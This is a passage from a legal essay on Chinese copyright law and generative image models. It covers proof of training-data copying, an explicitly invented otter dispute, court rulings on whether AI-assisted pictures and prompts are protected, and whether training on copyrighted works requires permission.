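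A claimant who tests an image service brings AI-generated pictures to court, so the rules on AI-generated evidence matter here too. Sun writes that judges should consider how the party designed the prompts, how the prompts influenced the result and whether repeated tests were consistent. A claimant who uploads the original drawing and asks for a variation proves very little about the training data. A picture generated from a short, general prompt is better evidence, especially if it contains odd details of the original that were not in the prompt.

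Repetition matters because image models use chance. Many start from random noise set by a number called the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed will normally give the same or nearly the same picture, but changing the seed can change the picture greatly. Courts can run such tests themselves. In Li v. Liu, a case about copyright in an AI-generated picture, the court examined the image model Stable Diffusion during the hearing, and changing individual prompt words or settings produced a different picture (Beijing Internet Court, 2025, *涉人工智能典型案例*).

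A claimant can also mislead a court by showing it only selected results. If a model produces a close match to a certain drawing by chance once in every 1,000 pictures, someone who generates 3,000 pictures has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one match (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). A court that sees only the matching picture may take it as proof of copying, although it proves very little when considered with the other 2,999.

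Deliberately selecting which results to show the court can amount to fraud. In Liu Man (2026), *最高法答南都*, Si Yanli lists ways parties use AI to invent the facts of a case, including deleting or altering AI labels, entering special instructions, presenting selected results, and using "adversarial interference", which usually means small changes to an input that make a model malfunction. The court must dismiss a claim based on invented facts and can fine or detain the party, who may also face prosecution. Anyone who obstructs a trial by fabricating evidence with AI faces similar penalties under Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law. That law caps fines at 100,000 yuan for individuals and one million yuan for organisations, and detention at 15 days.

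According to the court's release, the Opinions also address the improper use of AI to collect evidence. A claimant is therefore safer testing a service as an ordinary customer would than using an AI agent to break through its access controls.

Lawyers and parties must check the statutes, judicial interpretations and cases in any filing or case-research report prepared with AI. They must tell the court that they used AI, and they remain responsible for errors. Si Yanli said that courts had already found several sets of invented cases. In 2025 a lawyer surnamed Yang submitted invented cases to a court in Tongzhou, Beijing, in a dispute over shares held on another person's behalf, and the court severely criticised the lawyer in its judgment. The same could easily happen in a copyright suit if a lawyer asks a chatbot for earlier rulings on Ultraman.

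Article 20 is about crimes that people commit with AI, such as fraud, and has little to do with proof in an ordinary copyright case.

### An invented dispute: Lin's otter

The following dispute is invented. Since 2021, Lin, an illustrator, has published an online comic about Dudu, an otter with a torn left ear, a star-shaped patch on its blue raincoat and a lantern without glass. In 2026, Lin finds a shop selling phone cases with almost the same otter on them. The shop made the picture with an image service run by Yunhe, a company that trained its own model in 2024.

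Lin goes to a notary, opens a new account with the service and enters the prompt "an otter in a blue raincoat with a lantern" 100 times. In 34 of the pictures, the otter has a torn left ear and a star-shaped patch, neither of which was in the prompt. Lin saves all 100 pictures and then writes to Yunhe. The company blocks the word "Dudu" but denies infringement, and Lin sues for damages and an order against further copies.

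At trial, the notary's record links the pictures to Yunhe's service. The judge treats the otter in a raincoat as an idea that anyone may use, but the combination of ear, patch and lantern as Lin's expression. Dated comic pages show that Dudu was online three years before Yunhe trained the model. This evidence is enough for Lin to meet the first step. Yunhe replies that its model had no contact with Dudu, and the judge orders it to produce its training records.

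**With full records**, the judge can test that reply. Yunhe has kept an index of the web address, date and digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file) of every training picture. A technical investigator searches the index for Lin's pictures, using a type of fingerprint that also matches resized or slightly altered copies, and finds 46 pictures of Dudu from a sticker website.

Yunhe can hardly deny access now, so the parties argue about fault instead. Yunhe produces a contract in which the sticker website promised that it owned the rights. This helps Yunhe, at least if it had checked the promise. But Yunhe responded poorly to Lin's letter, because it blocked only the character's name and an ordinary description still produced the otter. The judge would probably order Yunhe to check finished pictures for Dudu and award Lin a modest sum.

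The same records could also help Yunhe win. Suppose the investigator finds no picture of Dudu but finds a nineteenth-century print of an otter with a torn ear, a star on its coat and a broken lantern, and Lin admits using it as a model. Lin cannot claim copyright in features that come from the old print, so the claim fails unless the pictures also share something that Lin added.

**If Yunhe has lost its records**, the judge needs to know when and why. If the company deleted the index after receiving Lin's letter, the judge may presume that Dudu was in the training data. The presumption is harder to justify if Yunhe deleted the index during a routine change of servers a year earlier, before anyone had complained, because it did not refuse to hand over evidence or destroy it to defeat a claim. Yunhe would still need other evidence against Lin's 34 pictures, such as old backups, invoices from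 data suppliers or a test of the model by an independent expert. If Yunhe had none, Lin would probably still win on copying.

The missing records would matter more if Lin's own evidence were weaker. If only two of the 100 pictures had a star-shaped patch and none had a torn ear, a judge might be unable to decide whether the model had copied Dudu. The result would then depend on which side bears the risk of uncertainty. Even a presumption against Yunhe would cover only what the missing records could have shown. Lin would still have to prove the loss, and the judge would have to find fault before awarding damages.

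**If Yunhe uses someone else's open model**, it has no training records to produce. According to Li Jian, the claimant's task is the same against developers and providers, but only developers have a duty to disclose. A judge should not treat Yunhe as withholding documents it never had. Yunhe can still show which version of the model it uses, what the developer published about the training data, whether Yunhe trained the model further, and what filters it runs.

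A technical investigator can enter Lin's prompt into the original open model. If it also produces otters with torn ears and star-shaped patches, they probably come from the original developer's training. If it doesn't, Yunhe's own changes are more likely the cause. Any further training would make Yunhe a developer for that part of the model, and Yunhe should then have to produce the records of that training.

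Yunhe cannot avoid liability merely by proving that another company trained the model. The Guangzhou court held Tab's operator liable even though another company had trained the model it used. Yunhe's best defence against damages is evidence of careful filtering and a prompt response to Lin's letter.

Lin could also sue the model's developer, who would have to disclose the training records. An order is difficult to enforce if the developer is abroad and has no business in China. If the developer gave the model away, it may try to rely on the exemption for free open-source software in Article 13. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Sun Mantao that the exemption is not complete and that courts should examine whether an open-source developer took reasonable care (*开源创新能有多大容错空间？*, 2026).

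### What each side should keep

A claimant should keep the whole test session: the date, the account, the version of the service, every prompt and setting, and all the output in its original files. Notarisation is the safest method, because courts accept facts in a notary's certificate unless there is enough evidence to overturn them. Visiting the notary before writing to the company is best, because the company may block the prompts or replace the model once it receives a complaint. The claimant also needs dated drafts and publications of the original work. An illustrator who made the original with AI faces the further problem of proving authorship.

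A trusted timestamp or a blockchain record is a cheaper alternative. These services usually store the file's fingerprint, so anyone can later check whether the file has changed, but not whether it was genuine to begin with. According to Sun, judges should closely examine the data as it was before it went onto the blockchain, and the platform's reliability. A continuous screen recording, from the empty account to the finished pictures, would reduce some of these doubts. Fang Jianzhong expects blockchain records and algorithm audits, in which specialists examine how a system works, to help courts more in future.

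On 16 April 2026, before the Opinions appeared, the law firm Han Kun advised developers to check their training data by source against two national standards from 2025 (Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng, 2026, *AI 纠纷解决（二）*). The standards are voluntary, but a developer who follows them will already have much of what Article 12 requires.

| Source of training data | What the standards require |
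|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the open-source licence, or written authorisation |
| Material the company collected itself | Collection records, including the addresses of websites; no material that others have clearly placed off limits |
| Data from suppliers or partners | Name and source of the dataset, a valid contract or licence, and a check of the supplier's assurances |
| Input from users | A record of each user's authorisation, with the service and the user's identifier |

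Websites often mark material as off limits with a robots.txt file, which contains instructions for automated collection programs. A developer who keeps a copy of that file from the day of collection can later show that the website allowed the collection. Under the standards, developers should not use bought data if the seller cannot provide assurances and supporting documents about the data's source, quality and security.

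These records show where the data came from, but Article 12 also covers the training process. A developer should therefore be able to say which version of the data went into which model, how it removed duplicates and what further training it did. Sarah Zhao of Rimon Law, writing after the release of the Opinions, adds that a company's safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints may influence a court's decision on liability. Developers should so also record when they changed a filter and what they did about each complaint. Zhao warns that good documentation does not resolve the underlying copyright questions.

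The Opinions do not specify how long developers should keep their records. A civil claim must normally be brought within three years of when the claimant knew or should have known of the infringement and who was responsible. Because a model may generate new infringing pictures for as long as anyone uses it, a careful developer would keep the records while the model is in use and for several years afterwards. The developer can delete the training pictures and keep the index, which takes up far less space.

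### Trade secrets and cost

Developers may object that their choice of data and their training methods are valuable trade secrets, and that a competitor could sue just to see them. Article 12 gives some protection by requiring the claimant to prove substantial similarity first. Under the 2020 interpretation on evidence, before anyone involved in the case sees confidential evidence, the court must also obtain a confidentiality agreement or promise from them, or order them not to use the information outside the case. A party can also ask the court to limit who may see the evidence. The Civil Procedure Law bars the parties from presenting trade secrets in open court.

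In Lin's case, the technical investigator could search the index on Yunhe's premises and report only on the otter. Lin would not need a copy of the index, but Lin's expert should be able to question how the investigator searched, since a search for exact copies would miss a cropped or recoloured picture. With such protections available, secrecy usually justifies restricting who sees the records but seldom justifies withholding them altogether.

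Cost is a problem for both sides, since an expert opinion on a large model could easily cost more than the courts awarded in the two Ultraman cases. The Copyright Law lets a successful claimant recover reasonable expenses, but claimants have to pay them before knowing whether they will win. Technical investigators reduce the expense somewhat because they are court staff.

A small developer may find it just as hard to pay for a full reconstruction of its training. The judge could start with a search of the index for one character and ask for training logs only if the result makes them relevant. Article 17's duty to guide the parties seems to allow this. This approach would also limit how much the developer reveals about other people's works, which matters because the index may show that it trained on thousands of them without permission.

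## Li v. Liu and later rulings: whether AI output has copyright

When someone copies a picture made with an AI model, the court must first decide whether copyright protects the picture at all. This question, called copyrightability, was not in doubt for Ultraman, because human artists had drawn him. The Opinions contain no rule on it. The answers come from a small number of rulings, beginning with Li v. Liu in the Beijing Internet Court in November 2023, and courts have since required more from the person who claims to be the author.

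### The test in the Copyright Law

Article 3 of the Copyright Law defines works as original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that can take a certain form. An Ranran reports that the drafters of the Opinions derive three conditions from this definition in their commentary: a human created the work, it is original, and it has some form of expression.

A finished picture has a form, so the argument is about the other two conditions. Originality requires that the author made the work independently and that it reflects the author's own choices. The law's implementing regulations define creation as intellectual activity that directly produces a work, and they exclude people who only organise, advise or supply materials for someone else's creation. Under this definition, a portrait painter creates the portrait, but the customer who orders it does not, however precisely the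 customer describes it. Much of the debate is about whether a person typing prompts is more like the painter or the customer.

### Li v. Liu

On 24 February 2023 Li (not the Li of the Medusa case) began using Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk. He chose a model, wrote prompts and negative prompts, and set the parameters. He asked for a "Japanese idol" and a "cool pose" and excluded "painting" and "cartoon" (Zhang Jinping, 2025, *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*). The program returned one picture at a time, and Li revised his prompts three times before he got the picture he kept. He posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu on 26 February.

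On 2 March Liu used the picture to illustrate an article on her own account on another platform. She cut off Li's signature watermark and did not say where the picture came from. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan (about 700 dollars).

The court first considered whether the picture was an intellectual achievement. It looked at the whole process, from Li's first idea to his final choice, and found that he had used prompts to design the figure and its presentation, and parameters to set the layout. The judges acknowledged that the prompts did not specify every line and colour. They compared Li to someone who takes a picture with a smartphone. Although the phone does much of the work, copyright still protects the photograph if it shows the photographer's original input. The judges thought the same rule should apply as tools improve and people contribute less.

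On originality, the court found that the picture differed recognisably from earlier works and that Li's corrections showed his taste and judgment. Because nothing suggested otherwise, it accepted that he had made the picture independently. The court's test of Stable Diffusion at the hearing supported this finding. Zhu Ge, the judge in charge of the case, said in a report by the news site Huanqiu that different people design different prompts and get different results, and that these differences can reflect their own original input. She added that courts must decide each case individually.

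Ownership was a simpler question. The model could not be the author, because Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors. The court held that Li was the author because he had set up the model and selected the result, and the picture arose directly from his intellectual input. The court classified the picture as a work of fine art, although it looked like a photograph. It found that Liu had infringed Li's right to be named and his right of communication through information networks, and ordered her to apologise and pay 500 yuan, a tenth of what he had asked for (Cao Bo, 2026, *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*). Neither side appealed. Li later waived the money and said the standard mattered more to him than the result.

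The standard is fairly easy to meet. Three rounds of revision were enough, and the court gave weight to Li's final selection, although people can select pictures they did not create, as they do when buying a print. The ruling also has limited authority. The Beijing Internet Court listed it first among eight "typical cases" on AI that it published in September 2025. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that such cases guide other courts without binding them. The Supreme People's Court had given typical-case status to only two of the eight, both about personality rights.

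Other courts nevertheless followed it. A court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, protected *Half Heart*, a picture that a property developer had used without permission. Its maker, who used the image service Midjourney, told an interviewer that he had once needed 80 to 100 rounds to get a satisfactory picture and now needed 30 to 50. A court in Wuhan protected a picture because its elements and effects matched the claimant's prompts, a relationship the judges called "mapping".

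### The butterfly chairs

The first claimant known to have lost on this point had designed children's chairs with Midjourney. She asked for a cute butterfly-shaped chair with a jelly texture, glassy material and a light background, and received three pictures, in pink, blue and orange. She posted them on Xiaohongshu with the prompts, hoping to interest a manufacturer. One contacted her, but the negotiations failed. The manufacturer and its partners then used her prompts to generate similar chairs, revised the design several times, and made and sold the chairs. She demanded 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) and an end to the sales.

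On 19 March 2025 the court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, dismissed the claim, and her appeal to the Suzhou Intermediate Court failed. The court accepted that copyright can protect pictures a person makes with AI as a tool, but only if that person documents the process and shows individual choices and changes, such as refined prompts and adjusted settings. According to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a comment by DLA Piper lawyers, the claimant had used the first output without further changes. When she entered almost the same prompts again, Midjourney produced clearly different chairs, and she acknowledged that its results were partly random.

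Randomness thus counted against her, although variation between pictures had helped Li in Beijing. The two findings are compatible. The Beijing picture changed when someone changed the instructions, which suggests that the instructions mattered. The chairs changed even though the instructions stayed nearly the same, so much of their design seems to have come from Midjourney.

But being unable to repeat a result is weak evidence on its own. A photographer cannot repeat a picture of lightning, and a service may have replaced its model by the time of the trial. A user who typed a single word could also repeat the picture exactly by fixing the seed, without having contributed anything more to it. The missing record of the user's choices is a better reason for the decision.

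### The cat pendant

The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim in a case it announced on 16 September 2025, after an appeal court had upheld the judgment. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) describes the dispute. Zhou, who made online content, had worked with a Beijing technology company and posted a picture of a crystal cat pendant in their WeChat group. The company used the picture in promotions in October 2023 and March 2024. Zhou sued, and the company replied that they had chosen the material and prompts together.

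Zhou had no records from the day the picture was made. During the lawsuit, Zhou tried to recreate it with the same software, which can write a description of an existing picture. The court called this an after-the-fact simulation. The words described the finished pendant and were not Zhou's original prompts. Anyone who had saved the picture from the chat group could have produced the same evidence.

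The judges applied the ordinary burden of proof. A claimant has to explain the idea behind the picture, the commands they used, and how they selected and changed the results, and support this with evidence. Judge Wang Yanjie commented that the burden is essentially the same as for a traditional work. But generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so a court has to examine more closely whether the person contributed anything original.

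Zhou lost for lack of supporting evidence, whereas Li had benefited because there was no evidence to the contrary. The facts also favoured Li more than Zhou, because Liu had never claimed to have helped make Li's picture.

### Prompts as ideas: the Huangpu ruling

On 6 November 2025 Shanghai's Huangpu District Court decided whether prompts themselves can have copyright. The claimant, a company from Chengdu, had written six sets of English prompts for Midjourney in 2022. They asked for jellyfish, butterflies, a gem tree, mushrooms and a carp in the style of Alphonse Mucha, a Czech Art Nouveau artist, as if drawn by hand on papyrus for an old encyclopedia. Midjourney displayed the prompts beside the pictures, and the defendant copied the prompts and generated similar pictures.

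*Copyright in AI Prompts* (Sookman, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. The claimant compared its prompts to a film script, which guides other people's work but is itself a literary work. It also pointed to unusual choices, such as depicting animals and plants in the style of an artist known for drawing women. The defendant replied that prompts only instruct a machine, much like keywords typed into a search engine.

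The court dismissed the claim. It said a detailed prompt is more likely to be original, but length and hard work are not enough. It found that these prompts were ideas because they listed their elements without grammatical or logical connection and used styles and details that were conventional in the field. The court left open the possibility that a more individual prompt could be a work.

The point about grammar is not convincing. Image models accept lists, so a claimant could make the same request look more original by rewriting it in full sentences, and still get much the same picture. The court's concern about how ownership would affect other users is more convincing. Anyone who wants a butterfly in Mucha's style on papyrus needs roughly these words. In Huanqiu's report on the case, Judge Hu Guyue warned that protecting such simple combinations could restrict the free use of language.

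The ruling does not decide whether the pictures had copyright. Li's prompts were also a list of phrases, but his picture was protected. Zhang offers a way to reconcile the two results by comparing prompts to a photographer's instructions. A photographer who asks a sitter for a playful look has not created an oral work, but the look is part of how the photographer arranged the portrait. Cao Bo instead argues that prompts are ideas, and that treating them as the author's contribution to a picture would extend copyright from expression to ideas.

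Commentators disagree about whether the courts have become stricter. Li and colleagues think the courts have moved from accepting basic human selection to demanding verifiable control and rigorous records. Lawyers at DLA Piper see one principle applied to different facts, since the successful claimants had revised their pictures and the chair designer had not. Both readings are partly right. No court has abandoned the rule that a person's original input can make AI output a work, but a claimant today would be unwise to rely only on a finished picture and a plausible account of how it was made.

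### Why the Opinions are silent

The drafters knew that claims of this kind were already common. In their commentary, they note that judges and scholars disagree and that no country has yet set a rule on whether AI output can have copyright. That is true of generative AI, although Britain introduced protection for "computer-generated works" in 1988, long before such systems existed.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because the statute does not specify how much of a work a person must determine. A judge can read "directly produces" broadly enough to include Li, or narrowly enough to exclude everyone who only types instructions.

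### The analogy with photography

The smartphone comparison in Li v. Liu has a long history. In 1884 the US Supreme Court considered whether Napoleon Sarony had copyright in his photograph of Oscar Wilde. The defendant argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The court ruled for Sarony because he had given his idea a visible form before he took the picture, by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light.

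Zhang identifies two conditions in this reasoning: the photographer makes the idea visible, and the camera then records it mechanically without rearranging anything. Neither condition holds for an image model, because a prompt describes a picture in words and the model itself determines the lines and colours based on its training. Zhang concludes that courts cannot simply apply the photography rule to AI.

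He does not reject copyright for such pictures, though. He would replace mechanical fixation with "controlled fixation", which would require the user to describe the key elements of the picture and make reasonable efforts to ensure they appear in it. A simple prompt would not be enough. Neither would one long prompt followed by a single picture, because the user could not show that the result came from the description rather than chance. Copyright would cover only what the user had determined. If a user carefully developed a dragon's face but left the castle behind it to the model, others could copy the castle.

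This is a better standard than the analogy alone, but it is difficult to apply. "Key elements" can mean the subject and mood of a picture or the exact curve of a jaw. Li's idol at dusk easily meets the standard under the first reading but probably fails under the second. The narrow protection would help more against someone like Liu, who took the whole picture, than against someone who generates a similar one. When someone generates a similar picture, Zhang would have ordinary viewers compare the pictures and then have specialists compare the prompts. The Zhangjiagang court also compared the prompts, but did so before it compared the chairs.

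### The machine between the idea and the picture

Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, object that the model weakens the causal link between what a person does and what appears in the picture. They divide the process into three decisions: the user chooses the prompt, the model determines what the picture looks like, and the user decides whether to keep it. They argue that the last decision comes too late to count as creation, just as a publisher does not become an author by accepting a book. They therefore reject the weight the court in Li v. Liu gave to Li's final choice.

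Wan and Li argue that adding instructions does not make a user an author, because it only makes the order more specific. They compare a user who keeps prompting to someone who keeps picking up leaves and throwing them away without ever making one. The US Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although the American artist Jason Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts to create it. Wan and Li accept that a person can become an author by altering the output by hand or with ordinary drawing software. If a user gives the model their own drawing, Wan and Li would protect the parts of it that remain visible in the output.

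The leaf comparison fits a user who keeps generating pictures until an attractive one appears. It fits less well when a user looks at a picture, decides that the coat should be red and the lamp further left, and gets exactly those changes. Wan and Li reply that every such change builds on a picture the model made. But a person who revises an old drawing can have copyright in the revisions without having made the drawing, so their reply shows only that any copyright the user has is limited to the changes.

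The order of the decisions doesn't settle the matter either. Wan and Li agree that someone who directs a painter stroke by stroke is the sole author if the painter merely obeys, even though the painter's hand acts last. Authorship therefore depends on how much freedom the instructions leave, which varies with the tool and the request. The chair designer left Midjourney a great deal of freedom, but a designer who corrects one small area at a time leaves much less, especially now that image models follow such corrections more closely. Wan and Li attribute these differences to technology rather than to the user's effort. They would generally deny protection to pictures made only from instructions, but allow exceptions in individual cases. Their objection is a better reason to scrutinize single prompts closely than to adopt that general rule.

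Unlike Wan and Li, the legal scholar Jiang Ge thinks a judge should ask what the person contributed and ignore how much the machine added, because tools have always added something. Wan and Li answer that a pencil makes no choices. They are partly right, since a court cannot know which features came from the person without also asking which came from the model. But once the court has identified the person's share, the size of the machine's share is no reason to deny protection for the person's share.

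### Whether protection harms human creators

Cao Bo worries more about what would happen if courts granted such copyrights widely. People who type a few lines would receive the same reward as people who learn to draw, so fewer would learn. There would be far more protected pictures, leaving publishers with more rights to clear and less reason to invest in any one work. Platforms could use their terms of service to collect the copyright in everything their users generate. Wan and Li add that AI companies do not need this incentive, since people already use their services for speed and low cost.

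Supporters reply that AI pictures have commercial value and that theft discourages the people who make them. Zhang notes that the maker of *Half Heart* received advertising commissions from well-known companies, and that Allen's picture won a prize and was copied many times.

Neither side has measured these effects. Refusing protection could hurt illustrators too, because a magazine that can copy AI pictures freely has even less reason to pay for a drawing. But a company that needs exclusive rights in a mascot would have good reason to hire an artist. Which effect is larger probably varies by market.

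A flood of AI-generated pictures is most worrying if copyright protection is automatic and easy to prove. Someone who generates ten thousand pictures overnight cannot show individual choices in each, and would lose most lawsuits under the standard in the chair and pendant cases. But a small business may pay just to avoid a lawsuit, so the standard reduces the danger without removing it.

Cao Bo proposes a compromise in which courts would protect only an original selection and arrangement of AI material, as they protect an anthology. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* on this basis, because its maker had combined many generated fragments into one composition. Cao Bo would also let others use such works without permission if they paid a fee. Courts can protect compilations under existing law, but this licence would need legislation. The proposal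 would deny copyright to a single picture that someone had refined over fifty rounds without combining anything, which seems hard to defend if those rounds determined how it looks.

### What a claimant's file should contain

The claimant needs records of how the picture was generated, whatever view the judge takes of these arguments. Judge Wang lists prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of what the person selected and changed. These are meant to let the court connect particular features of the picture to particular decisions the person made.

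Suppose a designer named Qiao makes a poster for a tea house showing a heron standing on a teapot in a flooded street. A sufficient file of evidence begins with a dated pencil sketch in which the heron looks back over its shoulder and its reflection shows a younger bird. The image service's original log comes next, showing Qiao's account, the model version, the settings and 31 prompts, each with the picture it produced. In the ninth picture the heron faces forward, and Qiao corrects this in the next prompt. Later entries show which areas Qiao marked for the model to redo. The file ends with a layered image in which Qiao redrew the reflection by hand. A judge can trace the pose and the reflection to Qiao, and can see that the model produced the shopfronts, which Qiao never changed.

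**An insufficient file** holds the finished poster, a dated Xiaohongshu post, one prompt that Qiao wrote down from memory, and a screen recording made after the dispute began. In the recording, that prompt produces several quite different herons. The post shows when Qiao published the picture, but not what Qiao contributed to it. The recording has the same weakness as the evidence in the chair case, and a prompt recovered from the finished poster would be no better as evidence than Zhou's.

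The user's creative choices matter more than the number of prompts. A log of 300 prompts that only repeat "more beautiful" would show effort but few choices, and the Huangpu court expressly distinguished creative input from mere labour. An unedited log is also more credible than a selection, because the failed attempts show what the user was trying to correct. Allen told the US Copyright Office about his 624 prompts but did not submit them. That would probably not satisfy a Chinese court.

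Copyright arises when a person completes a work, whether or not records exist, and the records only prove authorship. Zhang therefore sees no conflict between requiring them as proof and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids making protection depend on formalities. In practice, though, a creator who has lost the records still goes unprotected. Jiang would not require creators to keep such evidence, because doing so makes licensing and lawsuits more expensive. Zhang suggests that AI services offer a simple certificate of authorship and tools that record the creative process, so that creators need to reveal their full prompts only in court.

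Courts do not require records that nobody could be expected to have. In another of the Beijing Internet Court's typical cases, a platform hid a user's post of about 200 characters because its software classified it as unlabelled AI output. The user, Tang, denied using AI. According to the court's summary, a writer would normally have to produce drafts or source files, but Tang had written the post on the spot and had none. The platform had to explain its software's finding and lost because it could not. This exception is unlikely to help people in Zhou's position, because Tang's case was a contract dispute about text and a user of an image service can usually save a log.

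Careful records can also count against the person who keeps them. If the heron picture turned out to copy another artist's bird, the log that proves Qiao's control would also show whether Qiao had asked for that artist's work. Zhang regards this as an advantage, because users could no longer claim the picture as their own creation and then blame the service for the infringing parts.

### Deciding case by case

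For now, each trial court applies Article 3 to the evidence before it. The factors in the Supreme People's Court's five-year plan (a person's instructions, selections and changes) are similar to those the courts in Beijing and Zhangjiagang examined. The plan does not specify how many changes are enough or whether instructions alone can suffice, so two courts could rule differently on the same picture.

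The uncertainty affects people who never go to court. A shop that finds an AI picture online cannot safely assume it is free to use, because the shop cannot tell whether the maker has a log like Qiao's. A company that buys an AI-made logo may be unable to stop competitors from copying it. The company can ask the designer for the generation records and have a person redraw the most important parts. The designer can also promise by contract not to sell the logo to anyone else, but that promise does not bind a stranger who copies it. Wan and Li would leave such disputes to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law for now. That law could help against a rival who uses the logo to mislead customers, but probably not against someone who prints it on a shirt just because they like the picture.

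## Training on copyrighted works without permission

Developers train image models on enormous numbers of existing pictures, most of them copyrighted. Chinese law does not clearly establish whether they need the owners' permission, and the Opinions deliberately leave the question open. Courts have to rely on the Copyright Law, a regulation on AI services and a few remarks in earlier judgments.

### From collection to output

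Article 10 of the Copyright Law lists a copyright owner's exclusive rights, and the owner has no control over other uses. Looking at a picture or reading a novel infringes none of these rights, so whether training infringes depends on exactly what the developer does. *從技術本位到利益平衡* (Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer copies digital works into a dataset, then sets up a model with random parameters and adjusts them until they reflect the patterns of expression in the dataset.

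Assembling the dataset engages the right of reproduction, which expressly includes digitisation. The Han Kun lawyers explain that a copy in the legal sense must fix the work on a physical medium with some stability. A crawler makes such a copy when it saves pictures to a hard disk.

The lawyers think a developer has a stronger case if it loads works into memory or a temporary cache and clears them once training ends. China declined to treat such temporary copies as reproduction during negotiations on the WIPO Copyright Treaty, and again when it drafted its own regulation on online communication. The lawyers cite a case about Yicha, a website that converted web pages of novels into another format. The court asked whether the copies were brief, whether the conversion required them and whether they had economic value of their own. It held Yicha liable because the site kept the converted pages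 on its server after delivering them to readers.

Few developers of large models could rely on this distinction. A dataset that stays on disk for months while engineers remove duplicates, write captions and repeat the training looks more like the copies on Yicha's server than a temporary cache.

Adjusting the parameters is harder to classify. The Shanghai appeal judges saw reproduction as essentially a right of "re-presentation", under which a copy must be able to reproduce the work directly or indirectly. They therefore did not count Li's Medusa LoRA file as a copy. The district court had found reproduction from the taking of the stills through to the use of the model, according to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. Cai and Qiu take the appeal ruling to mean that training does not necessarily involve copying, but the judges' reasoning concerns the trained file. A folder of twenty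 Medusa stills can reproduce her, so it would meet the judges' definition of a copy, as would a dataset of a billion pictures. The definition could also count against a developer whose model has memorised a picture and returns it when given the right prompt.

AI outputs can involve the rights of reproduction, communication and adaptation, as in the Ultraman and Medusa cases. Courts disagree about adaptation. The Guangzhou court held in the Ultraman case that Tab had infringed the adaptation right, but HLC reports that the district court in the Medusa case found no adaptation, because Li's creative input was too small for the pictures to count as works.

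### The comparison with learning

An Ranran describes the two positions in the court's commentary. Supporters of free training consider it fair use, or no infringement at all. They compare it to human learning and say it does not affect the normal use of the works and usually does not reproduce them. They also argue that developers need vast numbers of works from widely scattered owners, so licensing each one would be extremely expensive and would hold back AI.

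The comparison with human learning fits the finished model better than the dataset. An art student who studies a thousand ink paintings learns how mountains and mist fit together, which no painter owns, and many of the regularities in a model's parameters are of this kind. But a developer who copies works into a dataset needs some legal basis for making the copies, just as a student would who photocopied a museum's entire catalogue and built a business on the photocopies.

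Li An (李安, 2024), in *机器学习的版权规则*, distinguishes machine learning that uses the expression in works from machine learning that does not. A program that learns to recognise road signs from photographs probably does not use their expression, and Li An would not count such training as a use of the works. Training that does use expression would be presumed to infringe, but the outcome would depend on its purpose. Learning from the expression of the public at large would be fair use unless an owner had reserved the right to refuse. Imitating an individual author would require permission, and scientific research would be exempt.

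This scheme clearly separates a general image model from Li's Medusa add-on. It is less clear how it applies to a service that trains on the work of ten million artists and then lets customers choose styles by artist's name. A court would probably have to judge the training by how the company sells the result, which may not be known during training.

### The cost of licences

Getting permission for every work in a large training dataset could be slow and expensive. Suppose a dataset contains a billion pictures by 50 million people, and a clerk needs ten minutes to obtain each person's permission. The task would take about 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,000 people working for a year, even if every owner were easy to find. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), by the law firm Haiwen & Partners, China has no established collective licence that gives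 developers broad access to works for training, and no special scheme for works whose owners can't be traced.

Yet Chambers also reports that developers increasingly buy training material from content owners and specialised data suppliers. Prices depend on factors such as quality, volume and exclusivity. A developer who wants a newspaper's archive may need only one contract if the newspaper holds the rights. The cost of licensing is therefore a good argument for allowing training without permission on scattered posts by individuals, but a poor one for allowing it on large catalogues.

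Even for scattered posts, this argument supports waiving only the need for permission, not the need to pay. Chinese law already has statutory licences, which let someone use a work without consent but require a fee. Cai and Qiu mention such a licence and fair use as possibilities that lawmakers and courts still have to study.

### Reproduction and competition

According to the commentary, opponents reply that generative AI can sometimes reproduce works from its training data or generate content that competes with them. They also think training is too varied for a uniform rule, since its nature and commercial purpose affect how much protection the works should receive. They further object that the existing fair use provisions do not cover training. The commentary cites the New York Times's American lawsuit over the use of millions of its articles as a prominent example of the dispute.

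Models can reproduce copyrighted works, but Article 12 already gives owners a claim when a model generates a close copy. A ban on unlicensed training would also affect developers whose models never generate such copies.

Competition is a harder problem. An illustrator known for watercolour foxes may lose commissions to a service that generates foxes in the same style without copying any particular one. Copyright does not protect style, so the outputs do not infringe, and the illustrator could seek a copyright remedy for the loss only by challenging the training. Supporters of free training can answer that the law never protected the illustrator from human imitators either. But a human imitator cannot produce a thousand fox pictures in an afternoon and does not need a stored copy of the illustrator's entire portfolio.

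Liu Yunkai (刘云开, 2025) argues in *人工智能训练作品的著作权合理使用进路* that training harms neither the value of works nor the legitimate interests of their owners. This is hard to accept where owners already sell training licences, because a developer who copies the same works for free deprives them of a fee. A defender of Liu's view could reply that nobody would pay the fee if the law did not require it. That reply is somewhat persuasive, since the size of the licensing market partly depends on whether courts decide that training requires permission.

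The objection to a uniform rule is the most persuasive. Zhang Huibin and Wang criticise attempts to determine fair use from the technology alone. They would consider what the developer will use the model for, its safeguards against infringing output, the type and quality of the works, and the stage of training. Under this test, a hospital that trains a program on audiobooks to transcribe doctors' dictation should have a stronger case for fair use than an image-generation service that fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's portfolio.

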